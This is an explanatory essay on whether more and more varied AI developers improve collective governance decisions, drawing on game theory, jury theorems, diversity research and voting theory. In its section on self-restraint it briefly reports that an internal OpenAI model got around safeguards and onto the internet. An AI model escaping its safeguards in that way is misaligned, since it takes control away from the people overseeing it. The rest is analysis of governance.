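# Do more, and more varied, AI developers improve collective decisions on AI governance?

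## Developers, decisions and what counts as a better outcome

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, promises and working practices that limit how organisations build and release AI systems. Governments decide some of it alone. Much of the rest comes from collective decisions, which are choices that bind or guide several AI developers at once. Examples include which tests a model must pass before release, what a code of practice requires, and whether everyone should slow down. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains models that are among the most capable of the day.

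People disagree about how many developers should take part in decisions on AI governance, and how varied they should be. A newcomer may know something the others have missed, but it may also want something they cannot give, or break its promises. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same trade-off in juries, legislatures and treaties, and much of what anyone can say about AI draws on their work.

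### Who the developers are in December 2026

The strongest public models come from a few American companies that keep them closed, which means customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT and Google makes Gemini. xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so that anyone can download and run the models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) names Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as examples. He reserves the term "open source" for developers that also publish training data and code, such as the research institute Ai2. Mistral, in Paris, has released open weights since 2023, and Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December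 2026. Public developers include a Swiss consortium that, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it. A few young companies promote themselves on safety. One is Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two partners started in 2024 with safe superintelligence as its only planned product.

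In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends heavily on the date of measurement, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both figures compare only public models. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open models are probably further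 behind the labs' internal models than these figures suggest.

The number of developers depends on the question being asked. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of top closed models. Even among top developers, two sensible measures give different lists. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that the seven models with the highest estimated training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is not among them, although it leads on Raschka's scores. About half of the notable models in the database have no computation estimate, including many of the newest and best.

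The list of developers that could soon train a frontier model is longer and includes Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon and perhaps Mistral. Legislators have set different thresholds for deciding which developers to cover. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law flags models trained with 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 9.4 × 10^26, far above both. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A developer whose training runs grew at that rate would go from the EU threshold to the California and New York one in about 19 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers every year without any decision to widen it.

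Anyone who downloads a released model's weights can train them further, including to remove safeguards, so nobody can count the people able to modify it. Many organisations also release weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten model designs from January and February alone, from firms including Arcee AI, an American start-up, and Ant, a Chinese finance group. An agreement among the organisations that train models can govern their future releases but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

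### Different evidence, different interests

Developers also differ in paradigm, a shared view of how to build AI, release it or make it safe. In July 2026 several of their leaders published rival plans within two weeks of each other, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that open models give defenders more tools. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques behind China's open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access protects against control by a few companies and governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed open models while selling closed ones, and wanted the government to be able to slow development.

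Some of this is diversity of evidence, meaning differences in data, methods and experience that lead people to make different mistakes. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how customers try to misuse it. A company that releases its model's weights can't see most of those attempts, but it hears from outside researchers who have studied the model's internals. Combining the two kinds of knowledge can correct mistakes in each.

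The same two companies also stand to gain or lose from different rules. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would have little effect on the closed company but would end the other's way of doing business. A developer's business model therefore makes it both a better source of information and harder to negotiate with. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's claim reflects its knowledge or its interests. Huang may be right about defenders, but Nvidia also sells chips to whoever trains and runs models. Similarly, Chinese open-weight models compete with Amodei's, though he may be right about them.

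More developers do not always mean more evidence, either. Amodei's complaint about copying concerns distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. A developer that relies heavily on distillation is likely to pick up some of the original's blind spots. Because the two then tend to make the same mistakes, adding such a developer to a discussion cancels fewer errors than adding an independent one would.

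### What it means to be at the table

Developers take part in governance in at least four settings, and "a seat at the table" is a different thing in each.

When developers **advise a regulator**, they have a right to be heard, but the regulator decides and does not need their agreement. This setting may soon matter more in the United States. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills now before Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Developers bring private information, meaning facts that others cannot easily check. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that regulators who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. An extra adviser gives the regulator more to read and another lobbyist whose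 claims it has to discount.

**Drafting a standard** lets a developer influence the wording. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and Hassabis's proposed body both fall into this category. If the drafters work by consensus, each can delay a clause and becomes to some degree a veto player, a participant whose consent is necessary to change the current policy.

In **signing a pact**, a developer's seat is its power to bind itself or refuse. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, has six signatories, all of them American (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A developer that does not sign blocks nothing, but the pact does not cover it. It also matters whether a company or its employees sign. Companies signed Nvidia's July letter in favour of open weights, whereas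 The AI Daily Brief observed that individual employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools to slow development deliberately. More than 1,200 people at the leading labs signed the petition, but their signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

The last setting, **self-restraint while watching rivals**, has no shared forum. Every developer able to train a strong model takes part, because the others adjust to what it does. Anthropic made this explicit in February 2026. It had previously paused the development of potentially dangerous models, but under its new policy, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026), it would not do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Yet both leading companies have since held back. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and onto the internet. In November,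 Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would follow.

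A case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against collusion, requires an agreement between competitors, so it can't be based on a company's decision to pause AI development on its own. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that purely voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern and that the risk depends on how much commitment a scheme demands. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer pausing separately to making a binding agreement, even though they can rely on each other less without one.

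### Four tests of a better decision

The first test of a decision is whether it is **accurate about risk**, meaning that it places requirements on what is dangerous and leaves the rest alone. This is hard even for a single company acting in good faith. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen fixed lists of safety requirements go wrong several times. Items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort (his figure, and surely a rough one), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

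A decision should also **fit the interests of those it affects**, most of whom do not train models. Askell and colleagues stress that the harms of AI often fall on people who neither make nor buy it, so developers have too little reason to prevent them. If ten developers agree, they may only have agreed to leave those harms with the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's plans for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that the company proposing the new pace is currently winning the race. Including users, workers or elected officials in the decision might address this objection, but adding a tenth company would not.

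**Speed** counts because AI changes quickly. Amodei says that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years before he wrote, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so a rougher rule that arrives in time for this year's models may be worth more than one that fits last year's models well.

Another consideration is **compliance**, or whether developers do what they have decided to do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

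A change that improves a decision by one measure can easily worsen it by another. Suppose the drafters of a release standard bring in three open-weight developers. The draft will probably become more accurate about what happens to weights after release, but it will take longer to write. The newcomers may insist on dropping the clause about withdrawing dangerous models, which is bad for the public if that clause was the useful one. They may then comply fully with the remaining text, whereas they would have ignored the stricter version.

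The plan in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, faces the same trade-off as it covers more developers. Its first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company, needed nobody else's consent, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Common limits among companies in democracies need government support because some of the coordination is legally difficult. A deal with authoritarian governments would cover the most developers, but its terms would be the hardest to verify.

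### Why developers who want to slow down may still race

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how a group can miss an outcome that all its members prefer. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race (develop at full speed) or pace (slow down so that safety work can keep up). The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for A (first) and B (second).

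| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects both confess, although both would have done better to keep silent. The bottom-right cell, where both race, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to AI labs, where AI may be safer if they all slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat.

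More trust alone would not lead A to pace in this game. To apply a simple condition from Askell and colleagues, let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is worth exactly 1 more whatever p is, so the payoffs must change for A to prefer pacing. Besides higher trust, their paper lists four such changes: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

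Suppose customers punish the less careful company, so the payoff for racing against a pacing rival drops from 4 to 2.5. Racing is now worth 2 + 0.5p, and A does better by pacing whenever p is above two-thirds. Both developers pacing is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is both racing, and which one they settle into depends on what each expects the other to do. With more than two developers, p may have to be the probability that all the others pace, which is harder to keep high.

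Real developers do not quite behave as the first table predicts. In a strict one-off prisoner's dilemma, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have delayed anything. There are several possible reasons for the difference. Developers face the same rivals repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation easier. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and a six-week delay is a small amount of it. OpenAI had also just had a security failure of its own to deal with. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the payoffs are better than pessimists assume, because recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the same practices. He has an obvious interest in this account being believed and offers no figures for it. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is very real. The dispute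 is about the size of the 4 in the table, which nobody has measured.

Two neighbouring fields study the rules for making collective decisions. Social choice theory studies how a procedure such as a vote turns many people's preferences into one decision, and which reasonable-sounding requirements no procedure can meet together. Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about, even when each participant knows something the rule-maker cannot see, such as what its unreleased model can do.

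## Theory of pooled judgment: when more voices are more accurate

Some of the questions that developers and regulators face together have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, such as whether a model can give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. How much help is too much is partly a question of values, which pooling evidence won't settle. On factual questions, though, a group can be more accurate than its individual members, and mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when adding people makes it more accurate.

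### Majority votes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The members are also independent, so knowing whether one is right gives no information about whether the others are. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

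Suppose a panel decides by majority vote whether a model passes a danger threshold, and each member is independently right 60% of the time. A panel of three is right if all three members are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total probability of 64.8%. The same calculation gives about 75% for eleven members and 98% for 101. If each member is right only 40% of the time, however, adding members lowers the panel's accuracy, from 40% for one person to 35.2% for three and about 25% for eleven.

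Experts can do worse than a coin flip on a particular question if the evidence is misleading. If evaluators haven't yet learned how to draw out everything a new kind of model can do, most of them will underestimate it, and polling more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Members also differ in ability. Suppose an evaluator who is right 80% of the time gains two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 74.4% of the time, less often than the first evaluator alone. Each newcomer would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the vote to improve on the first evaluator's accuracy.

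This problem comes from counting votes equally. A regulator who treats the opinions as advice can weigh each one by its source's accuracy. If danger and safety seem equally likely at the start, a warning from the evaluator who is right 80% of the time makes danger four times as likely as safety, and each contrary opinion from an evaluator who is right 60% of the time divides those odds by 1.5. Two contrary opinions leave the odds at about 1.8 to 1 in favour of danger, while four would reverse them. Weaker advisers therefore do no harm if the regulator knows how accurate each adviser is. Regulators seldom know this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any proxy for competence may mislead, which is one argument for leaning towards inclusion.

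### Errors that developers share

Condorcet's independence condition rarely holds in practice. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked under the same conditions, so secret ballots don't guarantee independence. AI developers use many of the same public benchmarks, read the same research and hire one another's staff, and some distil their rivals' models.

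Shared causes of error limit how accurate a group can become by adding members. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a revised jury theorem in which a group's accuracy, as the group grows, approaches the probability that the shared evidence points to the right answer (plus half the probability that it points to neither answer). As a hypothetical example, evaluators might all use the same set of tests, which is informative about 80% of models and misleading about the other 20%. If each evaluator is right 70% of the time in the informative cases and 30% in the misleading ones, one evaluator is right 62% of the time overall and a majority of eleven about 75%, but no panel can exceed 80%. Adding a different set of tests could help with the models on which the first set is misleading.

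For numerical estimates, a short formula captures the same effect. Suppose n developers each estimate some quantity, such as the percentage of cyberattacks that a model would complete unaided, and the group takes the average. Their errors average out to zero in the long run and have variance σ², the average squared size of an error. Any two developers' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. To find the variance of the group's average, add up all the variances and covariances, which come to nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², and divide by n². The result simplifies to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

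m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten voices at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voices. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 any number of voices is equivalent to at most 2 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 2 voices | 5 voices | 10 voices | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0** | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| **r = 0.2** | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| **r = 0.5** | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
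| **r = 0.8** | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This makes it possible to compare adding another similar lab with adding one that follows a different paradigm. Ten similar labs at r = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.82. An eleventh similar lab raises it to 1.83, while one whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to 2.16, more than twenty times the gain. Giving that lab's estimate about 35% of the weight, rather than one-eleventh, raises the effective number to 2.8. People who read the same papers are unlikely to make completely independent errors. But even a newcomer whose errors correlate at 0.2 with everyone else's raises the effective number slightly above 2 under equal weighting, which no number of similar labs could do.

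The newcomer also doesn't have to be especially accurate. In the plain average of eleven, an independent estimate improves the result as long as its typical error is less than about 3.4 times the others'. A weak lab that uses its own methods can improve a forecast more than a strong lab that uses the same methods as the others.

However, if every lab underestimates a risk by ten points, so does their average. Companies with different business models may also make similar errors. One that publishes its model weights, for example, may run the same safety tests as its closed rivals. And if several newcomers skew their estimates in the same direction to suit their commercial interests, their biases won't cancel out. We can learn the value of r for real developers only by comparing their judgments on the same questions.

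Discussion gives people more evidence in common, which makes their errors more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it should still improve judgments more often than not, because each person hears evidence that the others had. Variety also helps most in discussion, because members who already know the same things learn little from each other. A group could keep some independence and still share evidence by collecting written estimates before it meets.

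### What disagreement is worth in an average

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has popularised a result called the diversity prediction theorem. It involves no probabilities and holds for any set of estimates. Write s for one person's estimate, c for the group's average and θ for the truth. Each person's error is (s − c) + (c − θ), and squaring it gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

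Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)²

The squared error of the average therefore equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which Page treats as the group's diversity. Suppose a model would complete 40% of a set of attacks, and three labs estimate 30%, 45% and 60%. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The group's average is 45%, and the squared deviations from it are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. The theorem gives a squared error of 175 − 150 = 25, which matches the group's error of 5 points.

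The formula does not justify seeking disagreement for its own sake. The variance and the average error depend on the same estimates, so nobody can raise the variance and hold the average error fixed. If the third lab estimates 90% instead of 60%, the variance rises from 150 to 650, but the average squared error rises from 175 to 875, and the group is now off by 15 points. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses this point against Page. In his example, diversity rises more than threefold and the group's squared error rises more than fortyfold.

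It helps to have estimates on both sides of the truth. Suppose the truth is again 40%, and three similar labs say 50%, 54% and 58%. Their average is 14 points too high. A fourth lab with different methods says 20%. Its estimate is the least accurate of the four, but it brings the average down to 45.5%. If it had said 88%, which is just as far from the original average, it would have made the average worse. A lab with a different approach is more likely to improve the average, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

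### Groups that search for solutions

Groups also combine their knowledge in ways that involve little averaging. For example, people who design a test for deceptive behaviour in models build on one another's drafts. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that varied groups gain in such work because their tools work better in combination, rather than because their errors cancel.

The best-known evidence is a simulation that Hong and Page (2004) describe in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule consisting of three step lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible rules. A solver checked the points that many steps ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a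 group, solvers took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten rules that did best alone with a group of ten random rules. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best rules tended to share step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

The advantage roughly halved when the groups had twenty members, because the twenty best were more varied than the ten best. The random solvers also weren't much worse individually. In the one run for which Hong and Page give individual scores, the best rule scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

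They also proved that, under four conditions, a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of top performers chosen from a much larger draw. The first condition is that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and the second is that no solver always finds the best one. The third is that whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some solver can improve on its current one. The fourth is that exactly one solver is the best on average. The model leaves out communication problems and learning, and everyone in it agrees about which solutions are better.

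In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both Hong and Page's theorem and their simulation. She constructed a counterexample in which two solutions have equal value and the solvers move back and forth between them without improving, so the theorem needs a further condition that rules out ties. With that condition added, she considered it trivial. If six solvers are chosen by rolls of a die, fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always succeed together. The best fifty out of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Real employers do not choose staff this way. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which is well known to help search algorithms. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than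 the typical random group.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (Kuehn, 2017) replied that her mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, although Kuehn valued her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) defended diversity as the cause and argued that the dispute shows the need for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

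The most useful criticism is probably in the same paper. On a landscape of random values, a rule that does well is only lucky, so its success doesn't predict how it will do on the next landscape. Real experts can apply their skill to similar problems. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill did carry over, groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups.

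Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) go further, concluding in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that the models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which an able group outperforms a diverse one, because a member of the diverse group makes one solution worse and that group can end in a stalemate. His result also depends heavily on its assumptions, since he assumes that the able group always includes someone who can improve an unfinished solution.

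The simulation does show that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. What a developer adds to a group depends on what the others lack, which a ranking by individual performance may not reveal. The kind of problem also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for numerical estimates, and ability more than diversity for hard technical problems. By that pattern, a group protecting model weights from theft should probably recruit on track record, while a group forecasting what an unfamiliar kind of model will do has few relevant track records to consult and more reason to want variety.

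Hong and Page's solvers also accept every improvement that any of them finds, because they all have the same goal. AI developers' interests can differ, so an open-weight developer and a closed one may agree that a clause would reduce risk, and one of them may still oppose it.

### When a unanimity rule backfires

Even people who want the same thing may have a reason not to vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this for juries that can convict only by unanimous vote. In their model, requiring unanimity can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, and larger juries can make this worse, even though the rule seems to protect the innocent more strongly as the jury grows.

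The same reasoning applies to a panel that releases a model only if every evaluator votes "safe". Each evaluator has run a private test, and one of them has found signs of danger. Her vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote "safe", because otherwise someone else blocks the release anyway. She therefore decides how to vote by assuming that they all do. If they vote honestly, their results were all reassuring and together outweigh her one bad result, so she votes "safe" and does not disclose what she found.

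If everyone did this all the time, the votes would carry no information and her reasoning would no longer hold. In the model's equilibrium, evaluators with bad results therefore vote "safe" only some of the time. Suppose each test is right 70% of the time, dangerous and safe models are equally common, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. An evaluator with a bad result then votes "safe" 31% of the time in a panel of three and 81% of the time in a panel of eleven. The table compares the resulting errors with those of an honest majority vote.

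| Evaluators | Unanimity: chance of releasing a dangerous model | Unanimity: chance of blocking a safe model | Majority: chance of either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| **11** | 21% | 48% | 8% |
| **Very many** | 23% | 47% | near 0 |

If its members voted honestly, a panel of eleven that had to agree unanimously to release a model would release a dangerous one about twice in a million cases, but it would also block 98% of safe ones. Strategic voting removes most of that protection, and the loss grows with the size of the panel.

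Real evaluators may not reason this way. Some won't see the argument, and others value honest voting for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a slight preference for honesty can outweigh strategic motives in a large electorate, where one vote rarely affects the outcome. On a panel of ten developers, one vote affects the outcome fairly often, so a slight preference is less likely to be enough. Laboratory subjects in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* often voted strategically under a unanimity rule, although group results departed from the theory.

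The model also allows no discussion and treats a single dissent as final. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, changed each feature in turn, adding communication before the vote and allowing mistrials. He found general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer mistakes than any other rule. A release panel could similarly send an AI model back for more tests when its members disagree. An evaluator with a bad result would then have less reason to hide it, because her objection would lead to more tests instead of settling the decision.

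Communication helps only if people tell the truth, and they have less reason to do so when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable or when their own product is under review. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity appears to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Outsiders may also have reason to doubt a unanimous verdict. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts whose judges may be under someone's control. An honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree, so a lone dissent can make a conviction more trustworthy. If ten developers with similar products all declare a model safe, a regulator has similar reason to ask an eleventh that has nothing to gain from its release.

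## Voting theory: conflicting preferences, agendas and vetoes

Developers who agree on every fact about a model may still want different rules for it, because the rules would affect them differently. More evidence won't settle such a dispute, so they have to bargain or vote. The result then depends on the procedure as well as on what the voters want, and extra voters can improve the result under one procedure and worsen it under another.

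### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose three developers must choose between licensing for powerful models, a rule that requires only disclosure, and no new rule. The open-weight developer likes licensing least, because it might never get a licence for weights it can't recall. The start-up wants no new rule, but it prefers licensing to disclosure because a licensing office would keep its methods confidential.

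| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed developer** | Licensing | Disclosure | No rule |
| **Open-weight developer** | Disclosure | No rule | Licensing |
| **Start-up** | No rule | Licensing | Disclosure |

Licensing beats disclosure, disclosure beats no rule, and no rule beats licensing, each by two votes to one. Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members would prefer another option. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785, the same year he published his jury theorem.

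A chair who sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If two policies face each other first and the winner faces the third, the policy the chair puts last always wins when the developers vote honestly. If they look ahead instead, the order still determines the result, as the table shows. For example, when "no rule" comes last, the closed developer sees that licensing would lose the final vote, so it votes for disclosure in the first round, and disclosure wins both rounds.

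| First vote | Final opponent | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or disclosure | No rule | No rule | Disclosure |
| Disclosure or no rule | Licensing | Licensing | No rule |
| No rule or licensing | Disclosure | Disclosure | Licensing |

Cycles need not be common. If every ranking were equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) of three developers' rankings of three policies would produce one. With a very large number of voters, this rises only to about 8.8%. Adding policies has a larger effect than adding voters. With many voters and ten policies, the chance that no policy beats all the others is nearly 50%.

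Real preferences also have more structure than random ones. If the start-up ranked disclosure above licensing, every developer would have a favourite level of strictness and would like policies less the further they were from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite, here disclosure, beats every other option. A body that disagrees only about strictness can therefore add developers without creating cycles. Two newcomers on opposite sides of the median leave the result unchanged, and two on the same side move it by one position.

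### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could avoid cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his answer in its modern form. A procedure takes each voter's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and derives a collective preference from them. If there are more than two options and a finite number of voters, no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

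- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if no voter changes its ranking of two options relative to each other, the group's ranking of those two stays the same too.

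Majority voting breaks the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, always produces a ranking but breaks independence.

Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every combination of preferences and uses only rankings, but groups can still choose sensibly. Developers can safely use majority voting if their preferences are single-peaked, and a body can also collect grades, which carry information that Arrow's framework leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites evidence that discussion sometimes gives preferences a more orderly structure. The theorem applies equally to groups of two and two hundred developers, so it is not an argument against a larger group.

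Relaxing Arrow's conditions slightly doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined procedures that need to be consistent only in their strict preferences, not in their ties. If they meet Arrow's other conditions, they are all what he called "liberum veto oligarchies". A fixed set of voters gets its way when all of them agree, and any member of the set can stop the group from ranking one option above another if that member strictly prefers the second. If the set includes every developer, the group decides by consensus.

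### Voting for a second choice

Developers may also misreport what they want, as the evaluators did under the unanimity rule in the previous section. Suppose each of the three developers votes for one policy, and a tie means no new rule. If all three vote honestly, they tie, and the closed developer gets its worst result, no new rule. If it votes for disclosure instead of licensing, disclosure wins two votes to one, and the closed developer gets its second choice.

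Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that any significant voting system that doesn't use chance will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting its preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the result exactly. If a rule always picks a single winner from three or more options, and voters can have any preferences, the rule must have at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always gets its favourite, some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its preferences.

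The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how often voters would gain by lying or how much harm their lies would do. It also doesn't cover a choice between two options, where a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Gibbard later proved that a voting rule that uses chance can remove every reason to lie only if it picks at random among rules under which only one voter's ballot counts and rules under which at most two options can win. Under some other rules, a computer would need a very long time to find a lie that helps a voter when there are many options, but a developer choosing among five policies could try every possible ballot.

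Conitzer and Walsh describe several problems with strategic voting. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and nobody then learns how popular it was. Well-informed voters also gain an advantage over others, which would favour companies with large policy teams over newcomers.

When a requirement is a single number and preferences are single-peaked, setting it at the median of what developers ask for removes the incentive to lie. Suppose five developers want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days of testing before release. The average is 42, but the developer that wants 60 can move it to exactly 60 by asking for 150. The median is 30, and that developer can't raise it by exaggerating. The median is therefore safer for setting a limit that developers want to move, though an average may be better for pooling honest estimates of a risk.

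### What a new paradigm adds

An open-weight developer may raise a new dispute as well as take a new position in an existing one. Closed companies can argue about how strict the tests should be without asking whether a developer must be able to withdraw a model. A company with a non-standard architecture may object that the tests suit only the usual kind of model. Each such dispute adds a dimension, a scale along which policies can vary independently of the other dimensions.

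When policies can differ in more ways, a series of majority votes can lead to a policy that everyone likes less than the one they started with. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth policy, which requires developers to make the same disclosures separately to fifty state regulators. All three developers prefer ordinary disclosure to this, but the closed and open-weight developers prefer it to no rule. Starting from ordinary disclosure, a chair can propose licensing, then no rule, then fifty-state disclosure. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and all three developers end up worse off than at the start.

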